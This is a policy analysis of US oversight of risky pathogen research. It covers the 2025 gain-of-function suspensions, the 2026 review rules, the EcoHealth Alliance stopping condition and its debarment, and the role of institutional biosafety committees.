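People who wanted tighter control mostly welcomed the change. A commentary summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security" and expected the new policy to set concrete rules. Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in *The New York Times*, though he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky work. Britschgi's criticism is that agencies such as NIH would still have decided which experiments qualified for the tougher review.

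The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement, so nobody found out how well the policy would have worked.

### How NIH chose what to suspend in 2025

The order required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write the replacement and agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, quotes the definition, which covered research on an infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. A project that neither sought nor had yet achieved one of these outcomes fell outside the definition, however risky it was.

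NIH had already stopped accepting applications for such work in May. It then gave grant holders until 30 June to review their own projects and report any that qualified. It would end funding for work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and would suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in force. NIH said it would not accept requests for exceptions, which made the 2025 suspension stricter than the 2014 pause.

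OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement describing part of the selection. The director's office asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on pathogens, to identify projects that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. NIAID staff made a list and then removed the projects they judged not to meet it. NIH called that judgment inappropriate, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

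Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, gives a more critical account. Citing *The Washington Post*, it reports that Memoli overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had deemed safe. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the 40 or more that NIH suspended. It also cites a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

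The two accounts are compatible and differ mainly over whether the staff should have been judging the projects at all. NIH treated the list as a first screen to catch anything that might qualify, and left the final judgment to the policy OSTP was writing. On that view, a study could belong on the list even if experts thought it was safe. That is reasonable if somebody sorts the results soon afterwards, but OSTP missed its 2 September 2025 deadline by more than ten months. The studies that NIH's own reviewers thought safe stayed suspended along with the rest.

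NIH had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the clause about resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes behind drug resistance, which the bacterium has already developed in nature, and that others were trying to weaken the bacterium. This is a good argument about consequences, because one more resistant strain in a freezer would add little to the resistance doctors already face. It is less persuasive about whether the clause applies, because a study that produces a resistant strain to find the gene has still conferred resistance.

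Critics on the other side thought NIH had suspended the wrong projects. Richard Ebright, the molecular biologist who had opposed the H5N1 papers, noticed that almost no virology was on the list. He told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report projects, and that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. Ebright inferred the staff's motive from what was missing from the list. Memoli's intervention doesn't confirm that inference, because the projects he reportedly added were on tuberculosis, and restoring everything the staff had removed would not add projects they had never listed.

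### The 2026 rules, step by step

The U.S. government's replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026. Unlike the 2025 order, it also counts work as dangerous if there is a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, so a project can now qualify because of a possible accident. It creates a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after review. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organization on the government's list of concern.

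A proposal goes through the following steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the work meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. Everyone who applies for federal life sciences money must do this, however harmless the project. The institution attests that the answer is correct.
2. If the work may qualify, the researcher and the institution's IRE, which has at least five expert members, write an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying.
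3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for projects that the researchers missed. If it is considering a project in the "potential" category, the researcher and the IRE write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, including any changes to the experiments.
4. The ITPRB reviews the proposal, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation. The agency decides.
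5. If the agency funds the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The burden of proof depends heavily on how the researcher classifies her own work, at least until somebody checks. If she attests that it is in neither category, she can go ahead unless the agency disagrees, so an undecided case favours her. If she attests that it may be in the "potential" category, she and the IRE must produce a plan to "ensure" that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. Taken literally, that requires near certainty, which few biologists could offer for an organism that mutates.

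The IRE's members must have no conflict of interest with the research they review, but they write the assessment jointly with the researcher. In 2011, NSABB relied on Fouchier's own description of his results. Similarly, the ITPRB will start from a document that the applicant helped to write. The ITPRB may ask for more information, and security agencies must have a chance to contribute their own.

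After funding begins, a researcher must immediately halt work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, whether or not the ITPRB reviewed the project. She must notify the IRE, the funding agency and a designated official at her institution within 24 hours. She must also halt and report a reviewed project if its risk increases, or an unreviewed one if it moves into the "potential" category, but the policy sets no 24-hour deadline for those reports. In each case, the researcher has to notice the change that will stop her own experiment.

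To discourage false attestations, the ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, in which researchers state that their work is not covered. Even at that maximum, a false attestation has only a one in four chance of being audited, and the panel could audit none and still comply with the policy. The panel may also be unable to reach the maximum. If agencies received 20,000 negative attestations a year (an invented figure), the panel would have to audit 5,000 to reach it, or about 20 every working day, in addition to doing its reviews.

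The penalties may be a stronger deterrent. They include the loss of current funding and exclusion for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover three times the loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money. A dishonest attestation could therefore lead to a fraud case.

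A researcher may also lose her funding for "failure to recognize" dangerous research that she had not anticipated. She faces no comparable penalty for reporting a harmless project, although reporting it could delay her work by several months. Her university's lawyers will probably want her to report anything doubtful, but she may be tempted not to if she has a grant deadline.

### Possible but highly unlikely

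The policy uses several phrases for how likely a bad outcome must be, and defines only one of them.

| Phrase in the policy | Definition | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| "substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome | None | Whether the project is banned from federal funding |
| "has the potential" | Experts would generally expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood; possible but highly unlikely outcomes don't count | Which institutions must set up an IRE under one clause, and when an unreviewed project must halt |
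| "could potentially result in" a listed outcome | None | Whether the ITPRB must review the project |
| "may meet the definition" of dangerous research | None | Whether the researcher must halt and report within 24 hours |

Suppose a virologist wants to compare how several natural bird flu viruses grow in the laboratory. She isn't trying to change them, but viruses mutate as they grow, and one might become better at spreading among mammals. Eight of ten experts put the chance of this at one in 10,000, and the other two put it at one in 50.

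If the defined phrase governs the case, she can attest that the project is not covered, because most experts think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. If "could potentially" has its ordinary meaning, the outcome qualifies because it is possible, and the project must go to the ITPRB if the consequences could be serious enough. The policy uses "could potentially" both in its table of what agencies may fund and in its definition of the "potential" category. Read literally, the policy therefore requires federal review of a danger that she should ignore under another of its definitions.

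The officials who wrote the policy probably didn't intend this. Its definition of "has the potential" repeats almost word for word the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated". They seem to have replaced the old phrase, kept its definition, and then written "could potentially" in the clause where the wording matters most. The sensible reading is that "could potentially" also excludes highly unlikely outcomes. Otherwise a single panel would have to review a large share of American microbiology, since almost any culture of a pathogen could produce a dangerous mutant. An agency could settle the point with one sentence of guidance, but until it does, a researcher who relies on the sensible reading risks her funding.

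The sensible reading has a weakness of its own, because it considers how likely the outcome is separately from how bad it would be. Take the eight experts' figure of one in 10,000, and suppose the new strain would be as dangerous as the ones that Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind. With their 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic and 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, the expected toll for a year of the virologist's work is between

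0.0001 × 0.0001 × 17 million = 0.17, and 0.0001 × 0.001 × 1.6 billion = 160 deaths.

With Fouchier's figures, the expected harm, p × C, would be practically zero. But with the higher figures, a project that is exempt because the outcome is "highly unlikely" could fail the rule p × C < B by a wide margin.

The policy also judges projects one at a time. If a thousand laboratories each ran an exempt project with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous strain, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one did. The duty to halt and report offers some protection if the laboratory notices what it has made.

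A test based on expected harm would avoid these problems, but it would need the absolute figures that Gryphon couldn't produce. A verbal threshold at least lets a committee reach a decision. It is less clear how to apply the word "generally" when experts disagree. If two experts out of ten think the danger is real, the definition seems to let the other eight prevail. The relevant experts will also mostly be people who do similar research, a problem Osterholm complained about in 2012.

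The policy is also unclear about benefits. According to its opening section, the most dangerous research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", which suggests that no benefit could justify it. But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the potential benefit of medical countermeasures against the harm. The two passages are consistent only if benefits help determine whether a project counts as dangerous, but don't matter afterward. A researcher who believes a promising vaccine study is worth the danger would then have to argue that it isn't dangerous.

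The definition of the risk mitigation plan is harder to reconcile with the rest of the policy. It excludes any plan for carrying out "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, yet agencies may fund such research after an ITPRB review, which requires a mitigation plan. The definition may mean that the researcher must change the project until it no longer qualifies even as "potential", but a project like that would not need the panel's review.

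### Objections from both sides

Many microbiologists think the policy bans too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, as warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in facilities and training. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a similar fear among infectious disease experts that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared.

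The policy partly addresses the concern that a ban would weaken pandemic preparedness, since it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and lets "potential" research proceed after review. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, went further when Trump signed the 2025 order, saying that dangerous gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics". If he is right, a ban would not weaken preparedness at all. But he was judging the benefits of a whole category of research, and its boundaries are vague. His claim is much more plausible for an attempt to make bird flu more transmissible than for a study of how tuberculosis resists drugs.

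Segal's alternative could prevent many accidents, since human error was the largest source of risk in Gryphon's model. It would not reduce the risk that others misuse published results, which was NSABB's concern in 2011.

In July 2025 ASM had led a letter from 40 organizations that made a different objection, that the suspended research was already subject to a high level of review. Treatment Action Group likewise pointed out that all the suspended awards had passed peer review and complied with the rules on biological hazards. Those checks deal mainly with whether the science is good and the laboratory is safe. In 2006 the panel that called for experiments on how H5N1 might spread also paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly considered dual use. The letter's objection is more convincing for tuberculosis, where reviewers mostly need to worry about safe handling in the laboratory.

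Even some supporters of tighter regulation, including Lipsitch, worry about the 2026 policy's vague wording, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts who spoke to *Science* had made the same complaint about the 2025 order, although Lipsitch gave that order cautious support. The U.S. government presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones. The policy does set a single standard, but the earlier dual use rules relied on a list of named pathogens and toxins, so a researcher could at least look up whether hers was on it.

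Those who wanted stricter rules had feared a weaker policy. Ebright had called the 2025 order a "major step", but by September he thought the final policy might cover only research in China and other countries of concern. It also bans dangerous work in the United States. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until NIH let him go in August 2025, said the internal fights were about how much the public could see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. His side seems to have done fairly well on the bypass question. Agency heads can ask for a faster review of work that is critical to national security, but the ITPRB still has to carry it out. They may ask only if the benefits exceed the risks, which is partly what the review is supposed to establish.

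The public will see less than Nickels wanted. The ITPRB's annual reports will leave out sensitive material, and the policy doesn't require an agency to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation.

The panel's independence is also limited. The funding agencies set up the ITPRB and keep the final decision, and its members will include government officials, although Bhattacharya (2026) promises "independent, top-down assessments" in *Announcement*. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, which should rule out people whose grants are at stake, but an official from an agency that funds this research may still have some loyalty to it.

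To separate review from funding more thoroughly, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has repeatedly introduced legislation for an independent agency that would review risky projects before any department could fund them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) reached the Senate's calendar that September. Britschgi notes that only Congress can move oversight outside the department that pays for the research, so the ITPRB may be about as independent as a president can make it without Congress.

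The ITPRB can audit negative attestations. At least in principle, this fixes one fault of the P3CO panel, which had no way to find projects that both the researcher and the agency missed. Judging by Ebright's complaint about the 2025 list, this power could matter more than the 90-day reviews.

### Whether the panel and the guidance have appeared

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the ITPRB and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to research institutions. The policy is inconsistent about the second deadline, because its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, which would be 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure.

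In early September NIH was still holding all the flagged projects and had no new guidance on its biosafety page. By early December no announcement of the panel's members or the guidance seems to have been widely reported, though either could have come out quietly.

NIH's 2025 suspensions end only when both the guidance and the panel are in place. Even if the agencies met the November deadline and a laboratory submitted its full assessment the same day, a 90-day review would run until 15 February 2027, about nineteen months after the suspensions. Most laboratories would need longer, because an IRE has to help write the assessment before the ITPRB can start, and institutions have until 16 January to set up their IREs.

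## Approval with a condition for stopping: the EcoHealth Alliance grant

The 2026 policy gives researchers 24 hours to report that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH applied a similar rule to one grant in 2016, when it suspected that the funding pause covered some coronavirus experiments and EcoHealth Alliance disagreed. NIH let the experiments go ahead, and the researchers promised to stop if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

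A stopping condition like this lets both sides put off the argument about risk. The reviewer accepts that the hazard is unproven, and the researcher accepts that a particular result would justify stopping. The work continues until that result appears, and then the researcher has to persuade the reviewer before going on. AI developers' capability thresholds are a related idea.

### The letters of 2016

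The grant holder was EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how animal diseases reach people. NIAID had been funding its research on bat coronaviruses since 2014. Some of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists combined parts of different coronaviruses to learn which bat viruses might infect people.

On 28 May 2016, NIAID (2016) wrote to EcoHealth that this work might fall under the pause. The next year of the grant was due to start four days later, and NIAID would not release the money until the question was settled. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether the pause applied and why. It also asked whether the hybrid viruses were likely to be more harmful or transmissible in mammals than the natural SARS and MERS viruses.

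*Gain of function communications between EcoHealth Alliance and NIAID*, documents that the campaign group White Coat Waste Project obtained under freedom of information law, includes the reply from EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak. He argued that the pause targeted SARS, MERS and flu viruses. His team's SARS-like hybrids, he said, started from a bat virus that differed from SARS by about 10 per cent and had never been shown to infect people. The team added parts from other bat viruses, some even less like SARS. He also cited a published experiment in which a related hybrid killed far fewer mice than SARS did. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the MERS-like hybrids, which nobody had yet made, would be able to cause disease.

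The mouse experiment was decent evidence that the hybrids would be milder than SARS. It did not show that they would be milder than the bat virus they started from, and a hybrid could be much worse than its parent and still be milder than SARS. But Daszak compared the hybrids with SARS because NIAID had asked him to.

Daszak then proposed that if a hybrid grew more than "1 log" (tenfold) better than its parent strain, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, his team would immediately stop experiments with it and tell NIAID and a biosafety committee. His first letter named the committee at the University of North Carolina, which had no oversight of the work. When NIAID's programme officer asked why, Daszak said he had borrowed the wording from Ralph Baric, a virologist there, because he wanted an approach with some precedent. He said he would find out from Wuhan who would be notified,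 and he corrected the letter.

On 7 July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and made the tenfold limit a condition. NIH (2021) later told Congress that it had set such a condition "out of an abundance of caution".

Richard Ebright, the critic of the H5N1 papers, told Kerr (2021) that NIH had "in effect, delegated" to EcoHealth the decision about whether the pause applied. He also thought the tenfold allowance broke the policy. Some evidence supports his first complaint: internal emails described by U.S. Right to Know suggest that NIH's reviewers relied largely on EcoHealth's assurances and the Wuhan institute's reputation. The allowance is easier to defend. The pause covered work "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous but had no rule for results that nobody anticipated, and the stopping condition supplied one.

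### How the wording changed

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the history of the grant, shows that the condition did not stay the same for long.

| | EcoHealth's offer, June 2016 | NIH's condition, 2016 | NIH's condition, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | More than tenfold extra growth in certain cells, or more efficient growth in human airway cells | More than tenfold extra growth | More than tenfold extra growth |
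| Compared with what | The "parental backbone" strain, which the letter called SARS or MERS | The "parental backbone strain" | "Wild type strains" |
| What EcoHealth must do | Stop, report and discuss what to do next | Stop and send the data | Notify NIAID "immediately"; further work may need HHS review |

Whether a hybrid virus exceeded the growth limit could depend on which virus it was compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that SARS grows 100 times as well as the bat virus and the hybrid grows 50 times as well as the bat virus. The hybrid is far over the limit when compared with its parent, the bat virus, but well under it when compared with SARS. NIH's 2016 wording pointed to the parent, but "wild type strains" could mean either virus.

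In the 2018 version of the condition, NIH also no longer told EcoHealth to stop. NIH had left the condition out of the 2017 award notice. HHS says this was a mistake and considers the condition to have remained in force.

### The disputed experiment

EcoHealth's report on the year from June 2018 to May 2019 was due by the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021, after asking for it in July. The report described infections in which some hybrid viruses caused substantially more deaths and, as NIH read the data, a more than tenfold increase in "viral activity". On 20 October NIH asked EcoHealth for all its unpublished data. NIH maintained that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately. The dispute does not establish where COVID-19 came from.

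Daszak replied six days later that EcoHealth had already reported the same experiment to NIH in its previous annual report, in April 2018. EcoHealth also disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. NIH staff compared the two reports and concluded that they more likely than not described different experiments.

On 5 November NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute. EcoHealth had received nothing by January 2022, when NIH asked again. Daszak later testified that EcoHealth wasn't required to have the notebooks or to produce them. He had telephoned Shi Zhengli, his collaborator in Wuhan, who assured him that the experiments were the same. NIH did not accept her assurance as proof, and in August 2022 it ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant.

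The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) criticized both NIH and EcoHealth. The auditors agreed with NIH that including a result in an annual report did not count as immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined how or when EcoHealth should notify it. HHS policy required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but NIH waited nearly two years. The auditors also found that NIH had improperly terminated the grant in April 2020, a decision it reversed that July. They did not judge the science. NIH told them it could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment, a weaker claim than saying that the experiments were "more likely than not" different.

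If the growth exceeded the limit, EcoHealth's defence would not excuse it even if the experiments were the same, because an annual report was too slow. But if they were the same, NIH would look worse, because it would have had the result since April 2018, and HHS's chronology records no query about it before 2021. The experiment would also have taken place in the year when the award notice omitted the condition.

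EcoHealth's explanation for the late report, that NIH's online system had locked it out, is less convincing. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) quoted an NIH witness who said that somebody from EcoHealth had entered a wrong password one day and got in by another route later that day. NIH's records showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, Daszak wrote that once NIH renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file the report.

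### Suspension and debarment

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on 15 May 2024 and proposed to debar it, which would exclude it from federal grants and contracts for a fixed period. EcoHealth dismissed Daszak in January 2025, offered to appoint an independent monitor and promised not to conduct or fund research on recombinant viruses. The HHS official in charge decided that these changes "came too late". On 17 January she debarred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension, although debarments typically last no more than three. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced the same penalty for Daszak.

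The official cited EcoHealth's failure to follow the reporting condition, its late report, its claims about a single experiment and the lockout, and its weak effort to get the notebooks. HHS says only that the experiment had "possibly" produced more than a tenfold increase. Democratic staff on the House subcommittee went slightly further and wrote that the growth in both annual reports "arguably" exceeded the limit. EcoHealth lost its funding largely because of how it reported on the work and answered questions. Nobody outside Wuhan has checked the growth figures against the original records.

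### What a stopping condition needs

Suppose a project has a probability p of causing a disaster, and a stopping condition catches a share d of the dangerous results before they do any harm. The remaining risk is

p × (1 − d).

For the stopping condition to work, somebody has to measure the right thing and recognise that it has passed the limit, the reviewer has to hear about it in time and be able to check it, and the work has to stop. If each of these five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The condition would then reduce a risk of one in 1,000 to about one in 2,400. That reduction is worthwhile, but a reviewer who would refuse a project with a risk of one in 2,400 should not approve this one because of the condition.

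The measure has to be clear enough that two people with the same data would reach the same answer. NIH's condition set a limit of one log, or tenfold, more growth than the parent virus, but did not specify whether to measure growth in cells or in animals, on which day, or in how many samples. A hybrid could be ten times as abundant as its parent on the second day of an infection and no more abundant on the eighth. The limit also has to be well below the level at which a virus becomes dangerous, because the virus already exists by the time anyone can measure it. Daszak took his limit from precedent, and his letter did not estimate how dangerous a virus at that limit would be. Growth is only a rough guide to whether a virus would spread among people.

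A named person should be responsible for taking the measurement and comparing it with the limit. NIH's condition named the officials who should receive the data, but it named no one at EcoHealth, which it addressed only as "you". The scientists who could see the growth figures were in Wuhan, and Daszak expected to hear from them and then tell NIAID. Democratic staff concluded that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored growth in those experiments. Preferably, the person responsible should be someone whose own research would not suffer from a halt.

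"Immediately" was a poor deadline because EcoHealth could argue that an annual report satisfied it. The 24-hour deadline in the 2026 policy is much clearer, but it starts only when somebody notices a problem, so it does little if nobody looks. It would be safer to require a report on every growth test within, say, two weeks, whatever the result. Under NIH's condition, the lack of a report could mean either that no virus had passed the limit or that one had and nobody had reported it. If every test required a report, a missing one would be a breach that NIH could notice, as long as somebody there was checking.

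Access to raw records failed most completely. NIH (2021) had told EcoHealth that NIH's right to see records extended to organizations EcoHealth paid. But EcoHealth's contract with the Wuhan institute lacked the required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. Even with that clause, neither NIH nor EcoHealth could easily have forced a laboratory in China to hand over its notebooks during a political dispute about the pandemic. EcoHealth could have avoided the problem by collecting copies of the records after each experiment, while the institute was still cooperating.

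The parties also need to agree on the consequences in advance. EcoHealth had offered to stop and then take part in "decision making trees", without saying who would decide or what would allow the work to resume. The 2018 version said that HHS review "may" be necessary. The penalty came five years after the grant year in question, and depended on one official's view of whether EcoHealth could be trusted with federal money. Scientists have less reason to report a worrying result if doing so could end their funding. Under a better rule, an honest report would lead to a short halt in work on the virus concerned while the rest of the grant continued, and only concealment would lead to a loss of funding.

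### Whether the dispute only moves to the measure

One objection to stopping conditions is that they merely replace an argument about danger with an argument about words. EcoHealth and NIH did end up disputing what counted as enhanced growth and as notice. At a hearing in May 2024, a member of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic accused Daszak of relying on shifting official definitions to deny that EcoHealth had done gain-of-function research.

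The objection is partly right, but the new argument was much easier to settle than the old one. In 2016 the parties were trying to predict how viruses would behave, including some that nobody had made. In 2021 they disagreed about whether two graphs came from the same experiment, which they could have checked quickly with a dated notebook. That part of the dispute lasted because the records were missing, and better definitions would not have helped.

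Better definitions of growth would have helped, had NIH and EcoHealth written them before either knew whom they would favour. Each could have marked which of a dozen invented sets of results would require a halt, and any disagreement would have exposed gaps in the wording. They would have needed to agree only that the work would stop if tenfold growth occurred, even if they disagreed about whether such growth was dangerous.

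Some results will still be unclear, so the rule needs a default for them. The cautious default is to stop, but that would sometimes halt work over a false alarm. If a team compares three hybrids with their parent on four days, and each of the 12 comparisons has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a tenfold increase, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95^12). Researchers would reasonably object to losing months of work that often. But if the errors come from measurement, testing stored samples a second time would reduce the chance of a confirmed false alarm to about 3 per cent, without infecting any more animals.

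## Local biosafety committees and who can overrule them

In 2016, Peter Daszak wrote to NIAID offering a condition for stopping his work, but the letter named a university biosafety committee that had no oversight of the project. These institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are usually the first to review risky biology in the United States, and often no other body reviews it after them. An IBC can demand stricter precautions or withhold approval, but it must refer some questions to NIH, and sometimes a funder or a city intervenes without being asked.

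### What the committee decides

NIH sets the rules in its Guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which are a condition of its grants. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) needs at least five members who together can judge the safety of such work. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community, as a local health official might. If the institution works at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest of the four levels of containment, its biological safety officer must also be a member.

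The institution sets up the committee, and the Guidelines don't limit the number of insiders. Two outsiders make up 40 per cent of a committee of five but only 15 per cent of a committee of 13. In its draft template for committee minutes, NIH recommends but does not require that at least one outsider be present for every vote.

A committee member may not help review a project that she works on, expects to work on or has a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. This rule covers the obvious conflicts, but it doesn't exclude a virologist who will want approval for a similar experiment next month. Nor does it cover the interest that every employee has in the institution's grant income. Osterholm had a similar worry about the experts who addressed NSABB in 2012.

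The researcher first proposes a containment level. The committee then independently assesses what level the work needs and checks the rooms, procedures and staff training. Finally, it votes on whether the project conforms to the Guidelines, a much narrower question than whether the work is worth doing. In terms of the rule p × C < B, an IBC does not weigh B. NIH has already decided roughly how much risk is acceptable by matching types of microbe to types of laboratory, and the committee decides which precautions a particular project needs.

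The default outcome while the committee deliberates depends on the type of work.

| Type of work | Who must approve it | When it may start |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the IBC | After both approve, and after at least 15 days of public comment |
| Making DNA that carries genes for the most lethal toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC | After both approve |
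| Putting recombinant DNA into people in a trial | The IBC and any other regulator with authority over the trial | After all of them approve |
| Most work that alters disease-causing microbes | The IBC | After it approves |
| Most low-risk work | The IBC | As soon as the researcher files the paperwork |
| Exempt work | Nobody, under these rules | At any time |

The rule on drug resistance is narrower than the 2025 executive order that led NIH to suspend tuberculosis research. The tuberculosis bacterium already develops resistance in nature, so many of the suspended studies probably would not have needed the director's approval under the Guidelines.

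For some experiments the Guidelines also set the burden of proof, and they do so more clearly than most rules on gain-of-function research do. A laboratory may put DNA from the most dangerous microbes into a harmless microbe at level 2 only after somebody has demonstrated that the DNA is a "totally and irreversibly defective" fraction of the original genome. Without that demonstration, the work must take place at level 4. The researcher therefore has to meet a high standard of proof, and everyone knows beforehand that inconclusive evidence means level 4.

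### How most disagreements end

A committee that dislikes a proposal seldom has to refuse it. NIH's template includes sample motions to approve a project as is, to approve it once the researcher meets certain conditions, and to defer it until the researcher supplies more information. It has no sample motion to disapprove, although the Guidelines allow a committee to do so. According to Boston University's *IBC Meetings*, the university's committee conditionally approves a project that needs minor changes, and the reviewers or the committee's staff check the revised version. The committee defers a project that needs major changes or that it lacks the time to review properly.

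Published minutes show small negotiations of this kind. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) record that in January 2026 the committee approved a coronavirus project "with edits" and recommended safer materials. A month later, according to SDBRI's *IBC Minutes* (2026), the committee at a San Diego research institute considered a plan to expose rodents to dust mite extract and a bacterial toxin. Its members asked about the safety cabinet in the animal room and added inhalation to the ways the material might reach staff.

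Other minutes are much less informative. Nova Southeastern University (2025) recorded a 5–0 vote to renew a project, and the only entry under "Discussion" was that another member had not yet arrived.

Compromise is easy because containment is a matter of degree. If a reviewer fears that a virus might spread through the air and the researcher thinks this is nonsense, the reviewer can ask for respirators and the researcher can agree without conceding anything about the virus. This works well for disputes about accidents, but not when the precautions have no bearing on the feared harm. Better biosafety cabinets in Fouchier's laboratory would not have reduced the risk that someone else might misuse his published results.

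### Refusals and performance

Nobody seems to have published a national figure for how often IBCs refuse projects, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals and demands serious changes to 40. The researchers revise 38 and drop the other two. The committee's refusal rate is zero, the same as that of a committee that approved all 100 without reviewing them. The share of proposals that a committee changes would be more informative, and the rate of accidents afterwards would be better still.

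Edward Hammond, who ran a campaign group on biological weapons called the Sunshine Project, made the best-known outside attempt to check the committees' work by asking institutions across the country for meeting minutes. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reposted press report, says that 82 per cent of public universities and 79 per cent of private ones eventually replied, but only 45 per cent of biotechnology companies. One biosafety officer vowed to answer "when and only when directed by the NIH to do so", although the Guidelines require institutions to provide minutes on request. Hammond asked NIH to suspend payments to nine institutions that had not replied. His survey is good evidence that transparency was poor two decades ago, but weaker evidence about safety, because a committee can review research carefully and still keep bad minutes.

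Gillum and Vogel (2022), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explain why the quality of review probably varies between institutions. Each interprets federal policy for itself, and there is no standard review procedure or even a standard definition of a biosafety officer. Federal grants don't pay for biosafety staff as part of research projects, so institutions must find the money elsewhere, and the jobs often have low pay and high turnover. Overstretched staff may then give a committee incomplete or incorrect information. Gillum and Vogel want funders to pay for studies of how institutions have applied the rules over the past two decades, since hardly anyone has collected that evidence.

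Such studies should now be easier, because institutions must post their committees' minutes. Researchers could count the conditions committees impose and compare how different committees treat similar projects. They would still need accident reports to find out whether the conditions made the work safer.

### What NIH decides, and the draft of August 2026

An IBC can generally require stricter containment than the NIH Guidelines specify without asking anyone, but with a few exceptions it needs NIH's approval to go below the specified level. It also can't approve an experiment that the Guidelines don't explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment. If a committee is too cautious, the researcher has to work under the extra restrictions, and NIH may never hear about it.

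As an exception, the committee itself may lower containment to level 2 for flu viruses that contain a minority of genes from H5N1. It should consider whether tests in at least two kinds of animal show that the new virus multiplies less and causes milder disease than its dangerous parent. NSABB had no such guidance in 2012, when its members argued about results from seven ferrets. The Guidelines don't specify how many animals are enough, but they do set out what evidence both sides should look for and which virus they should compare with.

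According to a summary by NIH (2026), participants at a University of Chicago event in February 2026 wanted institutions to be able to lower containment by themselves, though they acknowledged that institutions vary in expertise and resources. Members of ASM, the microbiologists' society, heard a suggestion at a meeting with NIH (2026) that local biosafety officers should have more autonomy. Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight, told NIH (2026) that IBCs need resources similar to those of other institutional bodies. The requests for autonomy and resources are compatible, since a committee with more authority would need more staff to use it well.

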